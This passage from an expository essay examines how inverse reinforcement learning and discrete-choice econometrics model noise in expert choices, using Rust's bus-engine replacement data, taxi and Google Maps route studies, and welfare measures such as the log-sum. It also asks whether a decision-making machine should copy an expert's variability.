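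The model predicts the average mileage at replacement less well. For the 1975 buses it predicts about 288,000 miles, but the actual average was 257,000. Rust notes that the gap is less than half a standard deviation, but that is the standard deviation of individual replacement mileages. The gap is 2.7 times the standard error of the average. Part of the gap arises because the records stop in 1985, so the actual average excludes five engines in the group that had passed 310,000 miles by then without being replaced.

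None of these results is evidence that the noise comes from hidden payoffs rather than another source. Every model Rust compared had Gumbel shocks, and replacing those shocks with an entropy bonus would have left each model's log-likelihood unchanged. A later test by Larsen and colleagues gave only weak evidence that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution.

### Predicting new trips on the same roads

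The unrestricted model of Zurcher's costs fits best but would probably predict worst, because it gives replacement a probability of zero in every interval where he happened not to replace an engine. If another bus had its engine replaced in one of those intervals, the likelihood would be zero, just as in the model of perfect choice. To catch this kind of error, analysts estimate the model on some of the data and test it on the rest, the holdout sample.

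In an early test of inverse reinforcement learning, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used their maximum-entropy path model in 2008 to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths in a holdout sample. This figure is better understood as the average share of each route that the model got right than as the share of whole routes it predicted. The model did slightly better than one with Boltzmann mistakes and clearly better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route.

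A score of this kind is a poor test of the noise model because it depends only on which route the model rates most likely. Suppose drivers take the main road on 60% of trips and a side road on the other 40%. A model that gives the main road a probability of 60% and one that gives it 95% get the same score, because both rate the main road most likely. Log-loss would distinguish them, averaging 0.67 per trip for the first model and 1.23 for the second.

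The comparison with Boltzmann mistakes also depends on the road network. Rawat and Rust explain that the Boltzmann model gives higher probability to routes with fewer forks, even when the total rewards are equal, and they count this as a fault, known as label bias. In the earlier example of three equally long routes, one on the left and two on the right that fork late, the path model gives each route a third of the drivers. The Boltzmann model splits drivers evenly at the first junction, which gives the left route half and each right route a quarter. We would expect this if the two right routes are nearly the same. If they separated soon after the first junction, a third each would be more sensible, but the Boltzmann prediction would not change. A model can therefore score better in one town than in another without describing drivers' noise any better.

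In the largest application, a study of Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. According to Rawat and Rust, the learned reward improved the quality of recommended routes worldwide by 16% to 24%. Barnes and colleagues model a driver as making a limited number of noisy road choices and then taking the best route from there. This is the Boltzmann model if only the first choice is noisy and the maximum-entropy model if all of them are. They introduced the limit to trade accuracy against computing time, not as a theory of how drivers think.

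A reward with more than three parameters for every trip can hide errors in the noise model, as the three routes illustrate. Suppose half the drivers go left. The path model can match this exactly if the analyst lowers the reward of both routes on the right by 0.69σ, and it will then predict new trips on these roads perfectly. If one of the roads on the right closes, the drivers still split evenly between left and right, but the path model predicts that 67% will go left. The analyst made up for the wrong noise model by assuming that drivers dislike the roads on the right, which works only while both are open.

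Recent studies of travel have mostly used fixed networks. Zhao and Liang (2023) applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to taxi trips in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust attribute its success there to two features of the problem: each turn leads to a known road, and the aim was to match observed trips rather than predict the effect of a change. Because a driver's preferences can't be read from the weights of a neural network, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary logit model to reproduce the network's choice probabilities, then interpreted the logit coefficients. This makes the learned preferences easier to understand, but the logit model inherits any errors in how the network represents the noise.

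A model can perform as well as human experts without accurately predicting how they behave. Rawat and Rust describe a 2021 study of simulated racing in which agents trained to minimise lap times matched human drivers' speed but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way, which lap times alone would not show.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Rust used his model to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. The parts for a 1975 engine cost $4,343, and at that price the forward-looking and myopic models predict the same number of replacements, because Rust fitted both to the same records. The myopic model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking model at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. Engine prices had hardly varied, so Rust had no data to test either model's predictions at other prices.

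Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin could run such a test in 2006 because Mexico had introduced a school subsidy in some randomly chosen villages but not yet in others. They estimated a model of parents' decisions from families without the subsidy, used it to predict the subsidy's effect, and compared the prediction with what happened in the villages that received it. Rawat and Rust cite the study as a case where a structural model accurately predicted how a treated group responded. The result is convincing because random assignment let the researchers measure the subsidy's true effect without relying on their model.

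Todd and Wolpin's test covers the whole model at once. The predicted effect of the subsidy depends on the rewards, the parents' beliefs about the future and the noise, so an error in one part can offset an error in another. To learn about the noise in particular, Todd and Wolpin would have had to estimate the model again with a different kind of noise and see which version predicted the effect better.

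Rawat and Rust name Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of serialised fiction as a second success of this kind. The study covers a platform where a reader can pay for the next episode immediately, wait until it becomes free, or stop reading. Lee and his colleagues used 15 months of reading and payment records and found two main groups of readers, which they call "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read". Together these groups account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

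Their model uses stopping as the anchor action. They assume a reader who stops gets a reward of zero and never returns, so the value of stopping is zero at every episode. With σ = 1, the value of reaching an episode is then minus the log of the probability of stopping there. In a simplified version where readers either continue or stop, suppose 10% stop at one episode and 20% at the next, and the discount factor is 0.9.

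- The odds of continuing at the first episode are 9 to 1, so continuing is worth log 9 ≈ 2.20.
- Reaching the second episode is worth −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, or 1.45 after discounting.
- The immediate reward for reading is the difference, about 0.75.

Zero is a more natural value for stopping than for most other actions used as anchors, because a reader who leaves for good gets nothing more from the story. But fixing it at zero is still an assumption about the value of whatever else she could do with her time. If a rival platform releases a popular series and more readers stop, an analyst who keeps the value of stopping at zero will conclude that readers enjoyed the episode less.

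Lee and his colleagues used the estimated rewards to simulate other ways of charging for episodes. Their abstract in *Selected Abstracts* reports that longer waits can shift reading towards paid episodes. It describes this result and the one about free access as counterfactual analyses and mentions no treated group held back to check them, so it supports the model's accuracy less than Rawat and Rust's description suggests.

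A separate project on the same page could provide a demanding test. Lee, Vineet Kumar and Sudhir studied real reductions in waiting times on an American fiction platform, covering 10,000 series and more than a million users. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate reductions could also raise revenue, but drastic ones could lower the number of paid episodes, except in some series with strong cliffhangers. To pass the test, a model estimated on data from before the reductions would have to predict this reversal, which extrapolating from a small change would miss.

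*Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) models Coursera students who weigh the enjoyment of a lecture now against the knowledge they build up over a course. It compares myopic students with forward-looking ones and checks the predictions against data from after Coursera changed how it released courses. Like Rust's comparison, this tests how far ahead people look, but not why their choices are noisy.

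In robotics, researchers can change the setting themselves. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu, Luo and Levine disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". Behaviour copied from the expert by generative adversarial imitation learning, which does not separate what the expert wanted from how its body worked, failed completely. An ant trained on a reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which does try to separate the two, developed a new way of crawling. Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that learned rewards could also guide a self-driving car in situations absent from its training. These experiments are good evidence for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour, but they do not show which account of the expert's noise produces the better reward.

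### Few direct comparisons

Researchers have seldom compared explanations of noise on the same data. Most studies that appear to do so compare estimation methods instead. O'Briant, in *Essays in Econometrics and Machine Learning*, compared Rust's nested fixed point with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the alternatives by a clear margin. In her simulations, the margin method was slightly less accurate but solved only a twentieth as many decision problems. She also found that adding economists' preference shocks can resolve the problem of many rewards explaining the same behaviour. This supports modelling the noise in some way, but the simulations did not compare hidden payoffs, mistakes and difficulty in acquiring information as explanations for it.

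O'Briant then applied both methods to New York taxi drivers during the morning commute in 2013. The margin method accepted a wider range of payoffs because its measure of fit changed little from one candidate to the next. But its comparison of the drivers' average features with the model's helped her decide how much to smooth the estimated transition probabilities. She could not observe the drivers' true payoffs, so a narrower range of estimates was not necessarily more accurate.

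Kang and colleagues compared their estimator with existing ones on simulated versions of Rust's engine problem, including one with a very large number of states, and found that theirs matched or outperformed the others. They treat hidden payoffs and entropy as equivalent, so their results are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Comparisons that vary the noise model usually change one assumption and keep the rest. Mai and colleagues' nested route model predicted held-out trips better than the ordinary logit, but both models attribute the noise to hidden payoffs. Dean and Neligh compared several versions of rational inattention on the same students, each with a different information cost function. The taxi and Google Maps studies come closer to a full comparison because they test Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models on real trips. However, they judge the models by how well they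 predict routes on an unchanged network, where a flexible reward can make up for the wrong noise model.

A more decisive study would fit models of hidden payoffs, costly information and Boltzmann mistakes to the same choices, with the same restrictions on the reward, and then compare their predictions after a known change in payoffs. Doubling the costs in the engine example separated Gumbel shocks from Boltzmann mistakes in this way. Todd and Wolpin's experiment suited such a comparison because a randomly chosen group experienced a known change in payoffs, but they did not fit rival models of the noise.

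## Whether the noise counts as a benefit to the chooser

Two accounts of noise can predict every choice equally well and still imply different conclusions about how well off those choices leave the chooser. An economist has to decide between the accounts before judging whether a new tax or railway line benefits people, and an engineer has to do so before deciding whether a machine that has learned an expert's reward should also copy the expert's variability.

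### Different values for the same behaviour

In the engine example, the owner with σ = 1 replaces 17.5% of good engines and 47.5% of worn ones. Rawat and Rust show how to split the value of his behaviour into a part from recorded rewards and a part from shocks, each with its own linear equation. For an owner who starts with a good engine, the part from recorded rewards is −8.15 and the part from shocks is 5.58. The accounts differ on whether to count the 5.58 as a benefit to the owner.

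| What the noise is | Added to the recorded −8.15 | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden payoffs | +5.58 | −2.57 |
| Mistakes | 0 | −8.15 |
| Effort of control, with a coin toss as the default | −1.35 | −9.50 |

An owner who chooses perfectly and faces no shocks gets a value of −6.21. The noisy owner is much better off or much worse off than this, depending on whether the noise counts as a benefit.

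The owner in the second row must make exactly the same choices, but by mistake. A Boltzmann-rational owner with these costs does not fit, because he replaces slightly more engines. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes a more suitable error, in which people mismeasure their own utility and maximise the result. The engine's owner might hear rattles that mean nothing, act on them, and expect next month's rattles to be just as informative. His choices would match those of an owner whose rattles do mean something.

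Only part of the noise may count as a benefit to the chooser. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2022) studied policies that make one option the default, and assumed that only a fraction of the apparent burden of opting out affects people's welfare. If a fraction φ of every shock affects the engine owner's welfare, his behaviour is worth −8.15 + 5.58φ. His choices are the same for every φ, so we cannot infer φ from the log.

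Costly information is easiest to value in the one-off problem where half the engines are good and the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Every account predicts that the owner is right 73% of the time. His choice is worth 1.31 if the noise comes from hidden payoffs and 0.73 if it comes from mistakes. If he is rationally inattentive, it is worth 0.62, because inspection lowers his payoff by 0.11. If he had to inspect until he was certain, he would always be right, but inspection would lower his payoff by 0.69. That would leave him with only 0.31, so his errors are not a reason to make him more careful.

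If maximum entropy is only a rule of inference, the 5.58 measures the analyst's uncertainty, and adding it to the owner's welfare would wrongly treat that uncertainty as a benefit to him.

### The log-sum as a measure of surplus

Economists usually value a set of options by the log-sum, which counts the shocks in full. Rosen and Small (1979), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, adapted the standard tools of welfare measurement to choices among a few alternatives, including logit choices. de Jong, Daly and colleagues (2005), in *The logsum as an evaluation measure*, review how transport planners use the result. With σ = 1, the expected surplus in money is

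(1/α) log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) + C

where α is the value of one more dollar, assumed to be the same at every income, and C is an unknown constant. The constant cancels when a planner compares the surplus before and after a project.

A small increase in one option's payoff raises the log-sum by that increase times the probability of choosing the option. The gain from a better or cheaper option is therefore the area under its demand curve. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take the bus or the train, and the train's payoff rises by σ. Her probability of taking the train rises from 50% to 73%, and the log-sum rises by 0.620σ. Planners more often use the "rule of a half", which multiplies the improvement by the average number of trips before and after. In this example it gives 0.616σ.

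The gain depends only on the demand curve, so the shape of the shocks matters little if the data cover the change. *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024) proves that the welfare effect of changed payoffs is the same for every model in a family of additive random utility models, if the range of payoffs has no gaps. It also considers a version of the model in which people overlook some of their options. That version gives no meaningful bounds on the change in welfare from a policy that makes everyone consider a particular option.

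The log-sum is the wrong measure if people make mistakes. de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that utility may look random because consumers make mistakes, but their formula holds only if each person chooses the option with the highest utility. If the traveller's noise consists of mistakes, the better train raises her expected payoff by 0.73σ, more than the log-sum gives. If the noise is hidden payoffs, some people who switch to the train give up a good reason for taking the bus that day, and the log-sum deducts this loss. Treating mistakes as hidden payoffs can therefore understate a policy's benefit as well as overstate it.

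*Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020) measures surplus using only the underlying utility, without counting the noise. It interprets departures from the model as satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. The resulting bounds on gains from price changes allow for these departures and were narrow in the paper's application.

### What another option is worth

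If n options have the same value q, the log-sum is q + σ log n. Each doubling of n adds 0.69σ, without limit, even if the new options are copies of the old ones. The effect can be large when decisions repeat. In the engine example, listing replacement in two bays as separate actions, with the recorded costs unchanged, raises the value of starting with a good engine from −2.57 to −0.21. If a replacement costs $6,000, so that σ is $3,000, the second bay appears to be worth about $7,100. With three bays the value becomes +1.46, so the owner seems to profit from having an engine even though every recorded payoff is zero or negative.

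The gain is real if each option differs from the others in ways the analyst cannot see, as bays with separate queues do. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, accept this reason for including shocks, since researchers rarely observe everything about a product that matters to buyers. They object to assuming that every new product differs from the existing ones as much as those differ from each other.

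They argue that in most markets, products become more crowded as their number grows. If shops are spread evenly from one end of a street to the other, the average distance between pairs of shops is the full length of the street with two shops and half that with five. Early breakfast cereals differed in taste and healthiness, while some later ones may differ only in the colour of the box. In a logit model, by contrast, the twentieth cereal brings a new shock drawn from the same distribution as the first one's.

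Even without crowding, the gain from having many options depends on the tail of the shock distribution. If the shocks are Gumbel, a hundred equally good options are worth 4.6σ more than one, compared with 3.2σ more if the shocks are normal with the same spread. Choices among a few options provide little evidence about which distribution is right.

Estimates for real products can be implausible. *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (Petrin, 2002) studied the introduction of the minivan. Its ordinary logit estimates implied that the average buyer gained $7,414 from being able to buy a vehicle that sold for $8,722, and that a tenth of consumers would have paid over $20,000 for the option. Petrin developed a method that adds data on which kinds of households buy which vehicles, so that differences in taste explain more of the choices and the shocks less.

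Ackerberg and Rysman instead change how the shocks behave as products are added. In one of their models, products compete for space in a limited number of shops and the shocks belong mainly to the shops, so a new product partly displaces old ones instead of adding variety. In the other, σ falls as the number of products rises. They applied both models to data on the use of 428 Yellow Pages directories in 1996. The table gives estimated consumer welfare in each model's own units.

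| Model | One directory | Eight directories | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 0.20 | 1.02 | over 400% |
| Crowding in shops | 0.27 | 0.66 | 145% |
| σ falls with more products | 0.25 | 0.53 | 109% |

The contrast is large, but the figures for eight directories are mostly extrapolation, because fewer than one person in 200 had more than five. In the shop model, the estimated crowding effects are also smaller than their standard errors. The estimates of σ are much more precise, and they fall to about a third of their original size once a second directory arrives. Yet in that model the second directory lowers welfare from 0.25 to 0.20, although consumers could ignore it. Ackerberg and Rysman expect a smoother formula for σ to remove this oddity. The published version, Ackerberg and Rysman (2005), proposes a single alternative model. The evidence is strong enough to justify distrusting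 the ordinary log-sum when the number of options grows, but not to estimate the value of an eighth directory.

### Should a machine copy the noise?

Suppose an engineer has recovered the owner's costs correctly and builds a machine that can detect only whether an engine is good or worn. The machine could replace engines as often as the owner did, take the action with the highest recorded value, or keep every good engine and let the owner decide about the worn ones.

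| Who decides | Value if the shocks are real | Value if the shocks are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | −2.57 | −8.15 |
| A machine that copies his frequencies | −8.15 | −8.15 |
| A machine that takes the best recorded action | −6.21 | −6.21 |
| A machine for good engines, the owner for worn ones | −3.59 | −6.87 |

If the shocks are real, a machine does worst by copying the owner's choice frequencies. It replaces 47.5% of worn engines, as he did, but cannot pick out those with unrecorded problems, such as a rattle. It therefore incurs the same recorded costs without his gain from the shocks, which average zero across its choices. Choosing the action that is best on recorded costs does better, but still leaves the owner 3.64 (about $10,900) worse off than deciding for himself, a loss equal to the value of the information the machine lacks.

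If the shocks are mistakes, the same machine makes him 1.94 better off. If only a fraction of each shock is a real benefit, the machine does better than the owner when that fraction is below about 35%.

The other accounts lead to different advice:

- **Costly control.** The machine should take the best action if it can act precisely at no cost, which improves on the owner's −9.50 by 3.29. If precision is costly for the machine too, it should weigh its own cost, which may be nothing like the owner's.
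- **Costly information.** The machine should act on the best information it can get, so its sensors matter. In the one-off problem, a machine that cannot inspect the engine is right half the time and earns 0.50, less than the owner's 0.62. With a free and perfect sensor it earns 1.
- **Maximum entropy.** If entropy is only a rule of inference, the machine has no reason to randomise. It should copy the noise only if the owner values randomness itself.

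A machine may benefit from varying its actions, for example to explore an unfamiliar environment or to stay unpredictable to an opponent. But the right amount of variation for those purposes may differ from the expert's.

Sharing the decisions is attractive when the engineer does not know whether the owner's shocks are real or mistakes. Letting the owner decide about worn engines recovers most of what full automation loses if the shocks are real, and does only 0.66 worse than full automation if they are mistakes. This works because his information matters most where the recorded values are close.

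Experiments that compare imitation with reward-based training rarely address this question. Rawat and Rust cite Yiren Lu and colleagues (2023), who combined imitation with reinforcement learning for driving and had 38% fewer safety failures than with imitation alone. A safety failure is bad under every account of the noise, so the result does not show whether the other variation in the drivers' choices was worth copying.

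### Finding out what the noise is worth

In some tasks it is fairly clear, without an experiment, that the noise is not a benefit to the chooser. Rawat and Rust point out that people cannot be perfect optimisers if a chess program beats them all. Both players see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning, so a hidden payoff is unlikely to explain a losing move. The player may still have been right to stop thinking about the move when he did.

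For engines, the company could start by recording the hidden variables. It would then have to check that they affect costs as well as predict the owner's decisions, because even meaningless rattles would predict his decisions if he acted on them.

It could do so by overruling the owner at random, keeping a few of the worn engines he wants to replace and comparing their running costs with those of worn engines he chose to keep. If his shocks are real, the shock to keeping averages −0.71σ for the first group and +0.64σ for the second, a difference of about $4,100 per engine. If they are mistakes, the two groups should cost the same to run. The accounts would show the effect of a failing part, which makes keeping the engine more expensive, but not of a full service bay, which makes replacing it more expensive.

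The company could also ask the owner to review his decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. If he rechecks his arithmetic and reverses a decision without learning any new facts, it was probably a mistake. If he reverses it only after a mechanic opens the engine, he may have been right not to pay for that inspection. Regret after a breakdown is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a good decision can turn out badly. Harold Zurcher's answers to Rust don't settle whether his choices for the Madison buses were mistakes, because nobody asked him to reconsider why he replaced one bus's engine and kept another's.
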